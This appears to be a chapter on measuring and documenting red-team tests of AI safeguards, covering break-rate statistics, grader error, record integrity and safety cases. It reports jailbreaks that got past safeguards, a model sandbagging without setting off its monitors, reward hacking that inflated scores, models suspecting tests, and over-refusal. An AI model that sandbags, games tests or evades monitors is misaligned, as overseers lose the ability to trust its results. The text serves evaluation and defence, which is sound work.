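The time taken to find a single break also depends heavily on luck. If breaks arrived at random, with the same chance in every hour, a single break at six hours would be compatible with an average anywhere from under two hours to more than 200. The times for two equally strong models would differ by at least a factor of 40 about one time in twenty. Experts' times probably vary less than that, and the institute has tested many models, but results from several teams working separately would make the figure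 much more reliable.

### Attackers who stop without a break

Many testers run out of time before they break the safeguards. Statisticians call their results *censored*, meaning that a break would take longer than the testing time, by an unknown amount.

Suppose ten testers attack a model for up to 40 hours each. Three break it, after 6, 15 and 30 hours. Five work the full 40 hours and fail, and two give up after 10 and 20 hours. Dividing all 281 hours of work by the three breaks gives about one break per 94 hours. This is a better measure than the average of the three successes, which is 17 hours but ignores everybody who failed. Treating the other seven as if they had succeeded when they stopped raises the average to 28 hours, which is still too low.

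That estimate is reasonable if the chance of a break is the same in every hour. If testers learn as they go, the Kaplan–Meier method, familiar from medical trials, is safer. It considers only the people still working at the moment of each break:

- At hour 6, one of ten succeeds, which leaves 90% without a break.
- At hour 15, one of the eight still working succeeds, which leaves seven eighths of 90%, or 79%.
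- At hour 30, one of the remaining six succeeds, which leaves 66%.

A tester has an estimated 34% chance of breaking the model's safeguards within 40 hours. This is higher than the 30% given by counting three successes among ten people, because two of the ten left early.

Both methods give biased estimates when testers leave for reasons connected with their chances of finding a jailbreak. The 34% estimate is too high for the group if the two who gave up were the weakest testers, and too low if one of them had found a jailbreak and was saving it for a better-paid contest. Asking each tester why they stopped would help, though one who was saving a jailbreak might not answer honestly.

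The rule of three also applies to hours of testing in which nobody succeeds. Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty on Claude Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours before launch, according to HEAL Security. If breaks occur at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one give an upper bound of one break per 333 hours. Ten similar people working 40 hours each could therefore have up to a 70% chance of finding one. The bound also treats all hours as equal, although an hour without a break from a beginner is much weaker evidence than one from the institute's experts.

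Costs can be censored in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower bound, so it shouldn't appear in a table beside the $58 estimate for Grok 4.5.

### Whether a break gave useful help

All these measures depend on what the graders count as a break. HEAL Security reported that, within days of Fable 5's release, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator said he had got past its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* described an AI hacker's claim from the same period and Anthropic's reply that it wasn't a real jailbreak. An outsider can't easily settle such a dispute unless both sides accepted a grading rule beforehand.

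Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. It scores each one on four questions:

- *Capability gain:* how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- *Breadth:* how many different tasks or targets does it work on?
- *Ease of weaponization:* how much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- *Discoverability:* how easily could an attacker get hold of it?

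The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have scored high. The same output today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is a sensible measure of harm but a poor measure of the safeguard, which failed just as badly in both cases. Breaks of a developer's safeguards could also drop to level 0 because competitors had released equally capable models with weaker protection. Graders should record separately whether the attack got past the safeguards and how much it helped.

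OpenAI graded outside jailbreaks of Astra in two stages, checking first how wide a range of prohibited requests a jailbreak unlocked and then whether the jailbroken model could still do the work. Some attacks get an answer but make the model worse at the task, so the answer may contain errors. The four private teams that found no qualifying jailbreak may still have found some that failed at one of these stages. The universal jailbreaks that the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 were more worrying in this respect. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, writes that they appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

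### How graders disagree and make mistakes

Even with a good rule, two people can read the same answer differently. When breaks are rare, the share of answers on which they agree is a misleading measure of how consistently they grade. Suppose two graders each read 1,000 answers and mark 30 as breaks, but only 10 answers are marked by both. They agree on 96% of the answers, almost entirely because most are plainly harmless. Of the 50 answers that either grader marked, they agree on one in five. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

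Most large tests use AI graders because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers. When breaks are rare, even a small grading error rate is a serious problem. For example, an AI grader might grade 10,000 answers, 50 of which are real breaks. If it catches 90% of the real breaks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers, it will report about 145 breaks, of which about 100 are false alarms. The measured break rate would be 1.45%, while the true rate is 0.5%.

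If the testers know both error rates, they can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recognition rate − false-alarm rate)

The estimated share of answers that are actually harmful is therefore (1.445% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.5%. If the grader's false-alarm rate is really 1.2% rather than 1%, the estimate falls to 0.3%. People therefore have to grade a fairly large random sample by hand, including answers that the AI grader passed as harmless.

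Another approach is to use several AI graders. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of five AI models then judged every apparent success again, and at least four had to agree for it to count. This removes many false alarms, but the panel can't catch breaks that the original grader missed, and it misses some itself. If each judge independently recognised 80% of real breaks, four or more would agree on only 74% of them. Judges trained on similar material may also make the same mistakes, in which case five are not much better than one. The resulting count is cautious, so it is suitable for proving that weaknesses exist, but it makes the safeguards look stronger than they are if a developer cites it as the break rate.

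Cheating can also fool graders. A model is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking. The UK institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A grader that checks only whether the model produced the right password will miss the cheating, so somebody has to read how the model got it.

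### Refusals

A refusal is a success in a test of safeguards, but in a capability test it can make the model seem less capable than it is. On a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Both scores are above OpenAI's warning level of 36.4%, so the adjustment didn't change the conclusion, but it would have if the level had been 55%.

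A common adjustment, which SecureBio used for its tests of Astra, is to leave out the questions the model refused. This works if the model would have done about as well on the refused questions as on the rest. If it refuses mainly the hardest questions, the adjusted score is too high. Testing a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, avoids this problem, but the extra training may change the model's abilities. On one protein test, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is the cautious choice for a dangerous capability.

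In a safeguard test, a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score. If the bakery's chatbot did this, it would protect every recipe but couldn't tell customers when the shop opens. Testers therefore need to include harmless requests too. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that improvement was real, but Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. OpenAI says some of Luna's higher robustness scores may also reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

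### When the model recognises the test

A model can also distort a result by *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than it could. It might sandbag if a high score would lead the developer to restrict or retrain it. In a capability test, this makes a dangerous model look harmless, and the developer may then give it weaker safeguards than it needs.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6% to 100%. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found at least moderate signs in 52% of these samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the counterfactual versions. The scores alone can't show whether GPT-5.5 has no inclination to sandbag or behaved well because it recognised the test.

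Apollo's results for Astra were also hard to interpret. At a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The 52% came from a different test, so these lower rates don't show that awareness has fallen. All these rates are minimums, since a model may recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

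A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias a safeguard test in either direction. A model that suspects a red team may refuse requests it would have answered for an ordinary customer, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Or it may comply because it believes nothing real is at stake. The UK institute faced this second possibility when Astra attacked outside targets in simulated cyber exercises. Astra's reasoning often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how far this had influenced its actions.

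One partial check is to exclude samples where the model mentions a test and see whether the result changes. OpenAI did this after replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model showed signs of suspecting a test, so the difference didn't depend on the suspicion the models expressed. Realistic material also seems to reduce these mentions, since Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replays.

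Sandbagging is harder to check for. Anthropic reported that its monitoring, described in a document on Claude Mythos 5.1, had found no instances of it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the monitoring would have caught a model that was trying to hide its sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, and Astra did so without setting off the monitors built to detect sandbagging. A developer should test its monitors on planted cases before reporting that they found no sandbagging, and should report how many of those cases they caught.

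## Writing the test record

A developer can report how many planted cases its monitors caught only if somebody kept count at the time. The same applies to every success rate, cost and number of hours in a safety argument. A good test record lets a competent stranger recalculate the results, set up the same test again and see what went wrong. The published report can be much shorter, as long as somebody keeps the full record.

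### What the public learned from GAO's covert tests

In April 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the summary released on November 18, reports that each platform produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. Two plans were for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. In every case the investigators set off the platform's safeguards and got past them with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which is more thorough than relying on an AI grader.

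ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the experiment once on each platform. They randomly assigned the platforms to the two scenarios, labelled the platforms A to D in the results, and redacted model details to prevent misuse.

The tests therefore establish that safeguards on all four platforms failed at least once in April, but they show little more than that. A platform can offer several models, and the public doesn't know which ones GAO tested. With one run each on two different tasks, nobody could rank the four platforms even if they knew which platform each letter stood for. "Less than 12 hours" could mean 20 minutes or 11 hours, and GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The figure is also not comparable with the UK institute's times, which are for universal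 jailbreaks, because GAO needed only one plan.

The public read about the tests seven months after they took place, and the companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. Without the version numbers and the attacks, an outsider can't check whether those improvements would have changed the results.

GAO had a good reason to hide the platforms' names, since naming the easiest one to attack would send attackers to it. It also shared its findings with the companies that asked. But an investigator can publish figures such as the number of prompts, failed attempts and suspended accounts for each platform, identified only by letter, without helping anyone attack.

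GAO also says the information in the plans wasn't new, and that the platforms combined it within hours instead of weeks or months. A reader can't check that comparison without knowing how long similar investigators take with a search engine.

News coverage tends to make such results look firmer than they are. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) at least discloses that it is based on GAO's summary page, not the full 61-page report. Most people will remember the four names in the headline but not that the result for each comes from a single run.

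### What the published standards cover

Following OpenAI's playbook would have answered many of these questions. OpenAI wants outside evaluators to report six things: the claim, the task content, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The tested system includes the tools, harness and safeguards as well as the model. For the validity checks, evaluators should explain how they looked for distortions such as reward hacking and refusals, and how any confirmed cases affected the score. However, the list doesn't cover who the testers were, what terms they worked under or what the developer fixed afterwards. OpenAI also allows evaluators to omit information for security or confidentiality, but doesn't specify what they should write in its place.

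*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in a model report, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. Several of these criteria would also improve a red team's record. The developer has to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered this beforehand, as well as how long its staff had to consider the results before release and what they disagreed about. In one of the paper's invented examples, three of eight team members dissent, an outside panel splits two to one, and the chief executive then gets a briefing on both positions.

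STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion while describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that the criteria are not sufficient for red-teaming and that some may need adapting.

Small details of a test can change how models compare. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, it reported that the model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's report named the version it used, but readers had no way to know that the easier questions might be hiding an improvement.

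Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) use this example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compares the spring 2025 model reports for o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of their time. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part, but no report met any of the other seven. No developer gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The model reports came out before STREAM, which all three authors had helped to write, so the comparison shows what was missing at the time, not a failure to comply.

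The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, is by government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It covers automatically graded tests and excludes red-teaming, but it has the best advice on logs. It advises evaluators to keep all of the model's inputs and outputs, and everything that an AI grader wrote about the answers. They should also record the model version, the settings, the *commit hash*, which identifies the exact version of the test's code, and the company serving the model, because the same model can have noticeably different abilities when offered by different providers.

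The network also wants evaluators to note which settings they tried and discarded, and to tag each run as debugging, development or final. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from a network member, adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents. For now, red teams have to adapt the document on automated tests.

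*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting a single flaw in an AI system, modelled on the reports that security researchers send to software companies. The person who found the flaw gives the system version, the time, a description and the policy that the behaviour violates. The report also has a status, which changes as the company investigates and repairs the flaw. These reports are a good way to follow one failure from discovery to repair, but they record only failures, so nobody can use them to calculate how often attacks didn't work.

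### What a complete record holds

Together, these lists cover most of what an external red team's record should contain, though none is enough alone. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independence, fills the largest gap.

| Item | Why it is there | Asked for by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Readers can see what question the testers set out to answer | OpenAI, McCaslin and colleagues, International Network |
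| System version | A result applies only to the version under test | OpenAI, McCaslin and colleagues, International Network, Longpre and colleagues |
| Safeguard settings | A test with the filters off can't support a claim about the filters | OpenAI, McCaslin and colleagues, International Network |
| Testers and their terms | Skill, pay and restrictions affect what testers find and report | AEF-1, ISED Canada (conflicts of interest) |
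| Budget | The claim covers only attackers with similar means | OpenAI, McCaslin and colleagues |
| Effort actually spent | Testers may stop long before the budget runs out | OpenAI, McCaslin and colleagues |
| Raw logs | Other people can grade the answers again | International Network |
| Grading rules | Readers can tell what the testers counted as a break | McCaslin and colleagues, International Network |
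| Failed attempts | Nobody can calculate a success rate without them | International Network |
| Departures from plan | Readers can judge whether a change was sensible or merely convenient | McCaslin and colleagues, International Network |
| Disputes | A single agreed conclusion may hide a serious objection | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Fixes and retests | Readers can see what the developer changed and whether it worked | Longpre and colleagues |

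Budget and effort need separate entries because they can differ widely. If ten testers are allowed 40 hours each but stop after 12 on average, they spend 120 hours attacking the model, but a reader who sees only the budget will assume they spent 400.

Departures from the test plan can determine the result. Suppose a jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 80% of the forbidden requests, and one attack works on 16 out of 20. The developer then removes two of those 16 requests, saying they were badly worded. The attack now works on 14 out of 18, or 78%, and no longer counts as universal. The two requests may have been badly worded, but the reader needs to know that the developer removed them after seeing the answers.

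### One finding, written twice

Return to the bakery whose testers got the ginger cake recipe on the ninth day. The bakery could describe this in its report as follows:

> Finding 7. In March an expert got some recipe information out of the chatbot. We considered this a minor issue and quickly fixed it. We then tested extensively and found no more problems.

Every sentence may be true, but the confectioner can do nothing with it. A full version takes a few more paragraphs:

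> Finding 7 is a break. At 2:20 p.m. on March 9, tester C got the ginger cake recipe from version 2.3 of the chatbot, with all nine ingredients and their quantities. The answer filter and the thirty-message limit were on. C is a former pastry chef who works for a fixed fee and used one customer account. C had failed 30 times before this attempt and had used 11 of the 40 hours allowed. Tester D then used the same attack ten times on version 2.3 and got the recipe three times. Two graders separately counted C's answer as a break. One pointed out that the oven temperature was wrong, but the rule of February 20 covers only ingredients and quantities. The bakery changed the filter that evening, and on March 10 the same attack failed 20 times out of 20 on version 2.4. Five testers (a planned sixth fell ill) then spent 60 hours over five days looking for new attacks and found none. The bakery rates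 the finding as minor because C is an expert. C disagrees because the attack requires no knowledge of baking. The wording of the attack (about 300 words; sealed annex, page 12) is redacted because it may work on other shops' chatbots.

The differences are easier to see side by side:

| Short version | Full version | What the reader can now do |
|---|---|---|
| "In March" | 2:20 p.m. on March 9, version 2.3 | Find the log entry and the exact system |
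| "an expert" | A former pastry chef with a fixed fee and one customer account | Compare the tester with a likely attacker |
| "managed to" | 31st attempt, after 11 hours and 30 failures | Estimate the effort |
| "some recipe information" | Nine ingredients with quantities | Tell a break from a hint |
| "a minor issue" | The bakery's rating and C's objection | Form an opinion on the dispute |
| "quickly fixed it" | 20 failures out of 20 on version 2.4 | Check the repair against the old attack |
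| "Extensive further testing" | Five testers instead of six, 60 hours | Work out how much the clean result shows |
| No mention of a redaction | A note of its size, place and reason | Know that something is missing |

The evidence for the repair depends on tester D's ten repetitions. An attack that works three times out of ten has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing 20 times in a row, so the new filter almost certainly made a difference. If nobody had been able to repeat C's success, 20 failures on the new version would show very little.

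Finding no break in 60 hours is weaker evidence than "extensive" suggests. By the rule of three, the result is still compatible with one break every 20 hours. Readers of the short version won't notice this, whether or not the bakery intended it.

### Protecting the record from changes

A careful record loses much of its value if somebody could have rewritten it after the launch. The usual protection is a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. With a common method called SHA-256, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the bakery's log and its original hash can run the calculation again, and if the strings match, nobody has changed the log.

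The hash alone doesn't show when somebody made it, and a computer's clock is easy to set back. The testers can solve this by sending each day's hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the date and signs the result. The service never sees the log, so this doesn't add a risk of leaks.

A hash can't reveal mistakes or omissions made before it was calculated. If someone deletes embarrassing attempts from the log and then calculates the hash, it will match the shortened log. To make deletions harder to hide, the logging program can number every attempt and include the hash of the previous entry in each new one. Anyone who deletes an old entry then has to recalculate all the later hashes, and the new ones won't match those that the timestamping service has already signed.

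Comparing the log with a count that the testers don't control can also reveal missing attempts. If the chatbot's server handled 1,046 attempts and the testers' log contains 1,000, somebody has to explain the other 46. Testers should also tag each run as debugging or final before it begins, because a team that has just seen a final run go badly may be tempted to call it debugging.

The record will probably pass through several hands, so it needs a custody log that lists everyone who has held it, with the date, reason and hash at each handover. If the hash was right when the file left the testers but wrong when a lawyer opened it, the log helps identify which handover to investigate. The log doesn't settle whether a court will accept the file. Keeping it from the start is much easier than reconstructing it years later.

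The testers and the developer should sign separate statements because they know different things. The testers can vouch for what they typed, what came back and how long they worked. They usually can't see which version of the model answered or which filters were running, so the developer has to vouch for those details. If both signed a single text, they would have to agree on every sentence, and C's objection to the word "minor" might be left out.

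Even an honest record will need corrections. When METR lowered its estimate for GPT-5.4, readers needed to see both figures and the reason for the change. A correction should leave the original text in place and add the new text, the date, the reason and the name of the person responsible. If someone overwrites a wrong number, nobody can tell later whether the manager who approved the launch had seen the wrong number or the corrected one.

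### Public, restricted and sealed versions

A complete record of a successful attack is also a set of instructions for repeating it, so a leak could do serious harm. ISED Canada recommends as much transparency as possible, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. It advises against publishing dangerous test data, insights from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, or test questions that developers might otherwise use for training.

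A red team can follow this advice by producing three versions of its record:

- The *public summary* gives the claim, the system version, the terms, the effort and the outcome of every finding.
- The *regulator's copy* adds the logs, the grading and the disputes, but leaves out the working attacks unless the regulator needs them.
- The *sealed technical annex* contains the attacks themselves. Only people who have to reproduce or repair a failure may open it, and the custody log records each time they do.

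Readers of a redacted test record can't tell whether a redaction hides a dangerous method or an embarrassing result. The best rule is to allow redaction of the method but not the outcome. The public can then read that a tester broke the model's safeguards, how long it took and whether the repair worked, without learning what the tester typed.

Each finding should also keep the same number in all three versions. If the public summary goes from finding 8 to finding 10, readers will ask about finding 9. The total number of findings should appear as well, or the developer could drop the last few without leaving a gap. Every redaction should have a note stating its size and purpose. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which the developer replaces four steps of a laboratory protocol with a note that they ran to about 600 words.

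The public still can't read the redacted material, so someone else has to check it. Under STREAM, a developer doesn't lose credit for withholding sensitive details if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then provides a statement about them. That statement is much more useful if it specifies what was checked, for example that the institute opened all nine redactions, found only attack methods in each, and confirmed the summary's count of breaks. "An institute reviewed our evidence" could mean almost anything.

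If there are too many redactions to read, the inspector can open a random sample. Suppose a developer has made 100 redactions and five of them hide bad results. An inspector who opens 20 has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five, and would need to open 45 to raise the chance to 95%. If only one redaction hides a bad result, a sample of 20 will miss it four times out of five. The inspector has to choose the sample, and has to do so after the developer has sealed the record. Otherwise the developer could offer the harmless redactions for inspection, or move the bad results out of the sample.

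The developer can also print the annex's hash in the public summary, so that a regulator who opens the annex two years later can check that it hasn't changed. An agency in GAO's position could publish the hash of the list that links the letters A to D to the four platforms, then publish the list itself once the weaknesses no longer matter. But there are only 24 ways to match the letters with the platforms, so anyone could hash all 24 possible lists and see which one matches the published hash. To prevent this, the agency would have to add a long random string to the list before hashing it, and keep the string secret until it publishes the list.

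## Using the record in a safety case and a release decision

According to the bakery's record, tester C's attack worked on March 9 and failed on March 10, and five testers then spent 60 hours looking for another without finding one. The owner still has to decide whether to put the chatbot on the public website. The findings describe a few days in March, but he needs to know about the months after the launch, so the safety case has to explain what the findings imply about those months.

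Engineers used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety Cases* (2024) counts six industries in the UK that use them. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard, quoted in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

A *claim* is a statement that the developer wants others to accept, such as "the new filter stops C's attack". The *evidence* might be the log of 20 failed attempts, and the *argument* explains why the log supports the claim. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt the claim or the link between the claim and its evidence. For example, if the filter ran on a stricter setting during the test than it will at launch, the 20 failures are real but don't show that the filter will stop the attack at launch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls safety cases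 "defensible" arguments, and a developer can't know whether an argument is defensible until somebody has challenged it.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, points out that safety engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use, not from adversaries. A safety case about misuse has to assume that someone is deliberately looking for the system's weaknesses, so it needs a red team.

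The kind of red-teaming a safety case needs depends on its argument. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing, so the evidence comes from attempts to elicit that capability. The record of attacks on the safeguards belongs in a *control* case, where the developer concedes that the model is dangerous and argues that the safeguards contain the danger.

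### From a log entry to the top-level claim

The bakery's argument climbs from one line in the log to the decision about the website. Each step can fail in its own way:

| Step | Statement | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | On March 10, C's attack failed 20 times out of 20 on version 2.4 | The filter was on a stricter setting than it will have at launch |
| Lowest claim | The new filter stops C's attack | The attack works again with different wording |
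| Middle claim | A customer as skilled as the testers is unlikely to get a recipe | Sixty hours without a break are compatible with one break every 20 hours |
| Higher claim | The chatbot is unlikely to leak a recipe in its first month | Customers will together try for much longer than 60 hours |
| Top-level claim | The chatbot is safe enough for the public website | It tells a customer with a nut allergy that the wrong cake is safe |

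The evidence is weaker for the higher claims. The red team tested the lowest claim directly, but the higher claim also depends on how many customers will try to get a recipe. If 200 curious customers spend half an hour each, that makes 100 hours of attempts, and at one break every 20 hours the bakery should expect five leaks. The testers never looked for the last defeater, which has nothing to do with recipes.

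The owner can answer a defeater with more evidence or another safeguard. He can also weaken the claim, for instance by opening the chatbot to only 50 registered customers at first. If he accepts the doubt, the safety case should include it and his reasons for accepting it, so that later readers don't have to rediscover it.

### A published safety case for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* works through the same kind of argument for a hypothetical AI developer. The developer's model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so an inability case isn't available. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. In outline, the claims are:

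- The assistant doesn't raise the risk of a certain kind of harm above a threshold, T.
  - The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular pathway.
  - While the safeguards and procedures are in place, that help doesn't push the risk above T.
    - The tests don't overstate how well the safeguards work.
    - The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month.
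    - The risk forecast for the coming month is below T.
  - The safeguards will stay in place.

The red team's results support the claim about the tests. The developer turns each tester's log into a curve that relates hours of work to the number of forbidden requests fulfilled, then combines the curves to estimate how long a novice would need. This estimate is cautious only if the testers are better than novices and try hard. The developer therefore hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them large sums for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. It also doesn't train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through the routine patching that real attackers would face too.

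Hours of work are not yet a risk. To convert them, the paper uses an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would have happened without it. The expected harm in a year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of people who make an attempt, *D* is the damage from a success, *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to work, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after working for time *t*. The safeguards don't change what an attacker needs to learn. They make it take longer.

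Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the project takes 30 days without safeguards. From the red team's curves, the developer estimates that getting past the safeguards for all 60 requests takes another 45 days, for a total of 75. Ten people start each year. Five of them would keep going for 30 days but only one for 75, and anyone who finishes has a 20% chance of causing the harm. The safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 1 a year to 0.2. If the expected number with no assistant is 0.1 a year, the uplift falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The developer multiplies the remaining uplift by the damage per success and compares the result with T.

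Very little of this comes from the red team. Its testers measured the 45 days, while experts estimated the number of attackers, their patience and their chance of success. Expert assessment is also the only evidence in the example that the forbidden requests are representative. The paper calls its uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and warns that a developer who makes every estimate cautious may end up "crying wolf". Still, an explicit guess of ten attackers a year is easier to challenge than a statement that the risk is low.

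The month allowed for corrections also depends on the kind of harm. In the paper's simulation, the risk passes T three months after somebody finds a universal jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards, because novices need that long to use it. A developer who reacts within one month is therefore in time. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. Its timing also can't be applied to cyberattacks. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra needed only hours to break into the UK institute's hardest simulated network, so a month could be far too long. The paper leaves such fast harms as an open problem.

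### What account bans add to the argument

Constant bans would interrupt the testers' search for jailbreaks, so the hypothetical developer tests bans separately. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the system notifies them each time it would have banned them and adds to their total the time needed to get a new account. Another red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes six hours, a tester who worked for 40 hours and would have been banned ten times has a score of 100 hours.

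A simpler model shows how much can depend on the number of accounts. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts with bans switched off. Thirty attempts succeed, which is 1%, and 594 of the 2,970 failures set off a notice that the account would have been banned, which is 20%. On any attempt, an attacker therefore has a 1% chance of a break and a 19.8% chance of a ban (20% of the remaining 99%). Otherwise the attacker can try again. The chance that an account produces a break before it is banned is

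1% ÷ (1% + 19.8%) = 4.8%

A developer could truthfully write in its safety case that an attacker's account has only about a 5% chance of success. But an attacker with 20 accounts fails only if all 20 fail:

1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁰ = 63%

The average account lasts about five attempts, so 20 accounts allow nearly a hundred. The bans limit the attacker, but far less than a reader would expect from the 5% figure.

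The red team's record supports some of the assumptions behind the 63% much better than others:

| Assumption | Did the red team test it? | Result for the 20-account attacker if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 1% chance of success | Only as an average | 86% if practice raises the chance to 2% |
| A failure leads to a ban 20% of the time | Yes, for the testers' own behaviour | 85% if a more careful attacker halves the ban rate |
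| A ban on one account leaves the others alone | No | About 5% if the first ban exposes all 20 |
| The attacker has 20 accounts | No | 99% if the attacker has 100 |

The number of accounts matters a lot, and the main red team can't measure it. A second team can test the identity checks, but it can't legally buy stolen identities, so *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* relies on expert judgement for that part. Judging by the table, the developer should probably spend its money on linking accounts that belong to the same person. That would do more here than halving the break rate, which would still leave the attacker with a 39% chance.

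### When a result expires

A safety case should list the events that would make its evidence out of date, and name someone to watch for them. Four such events are likely to affect almost any red-team result.

*A new model version.* Because robustness can fall between versions, the old result can guide the new test but can't replace it.

The hypothetical developer updates its model and filters every 24 hours, so the system that the red team tested is replaced within a day. Repeating the whole test daily would be impractical. A workable rule is to run regression tests after every patch and start a new search after any change that could open a new route of attack, such as a replacement filter or a higher message limit.

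If testers needed 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak and somebody posts one online, the next attacker needs only enough time to copy it. In the earlier example, the 45 extra days disappear and most of the uplift returns. The paper's red team therefore keeps working after launch and searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as a novice might.

An attacker's chance of success can rise because attacks get cheaper, even if the model doesn't change. If a verified account costs $50, an attacker with $1,000 can buy 20 and has a 63% chance of success. If the price drops to $10, the same money buys 100 accounts and the chance rises to 99%. The hypothetical developer watches for a similar drop in the price of jailbreaks, and buys them itself when a novice could afford them.

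OpenAI's published rules cover some of these events. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. A jailbreak posted on a forum or a fall in the price of accounts meets neither condition. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also commits the company more broadly to reassessing safeguards when new evidence emerges. That should cover both events if someone is looking for the evidence.

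### Who argues against the case

The developer writes the safety case and wants to release the model. Its staff choose which results to include and how to describe the awkward ones. They can produce a one-sided document without lying if they stop looking for problems once the argument seems good enough.

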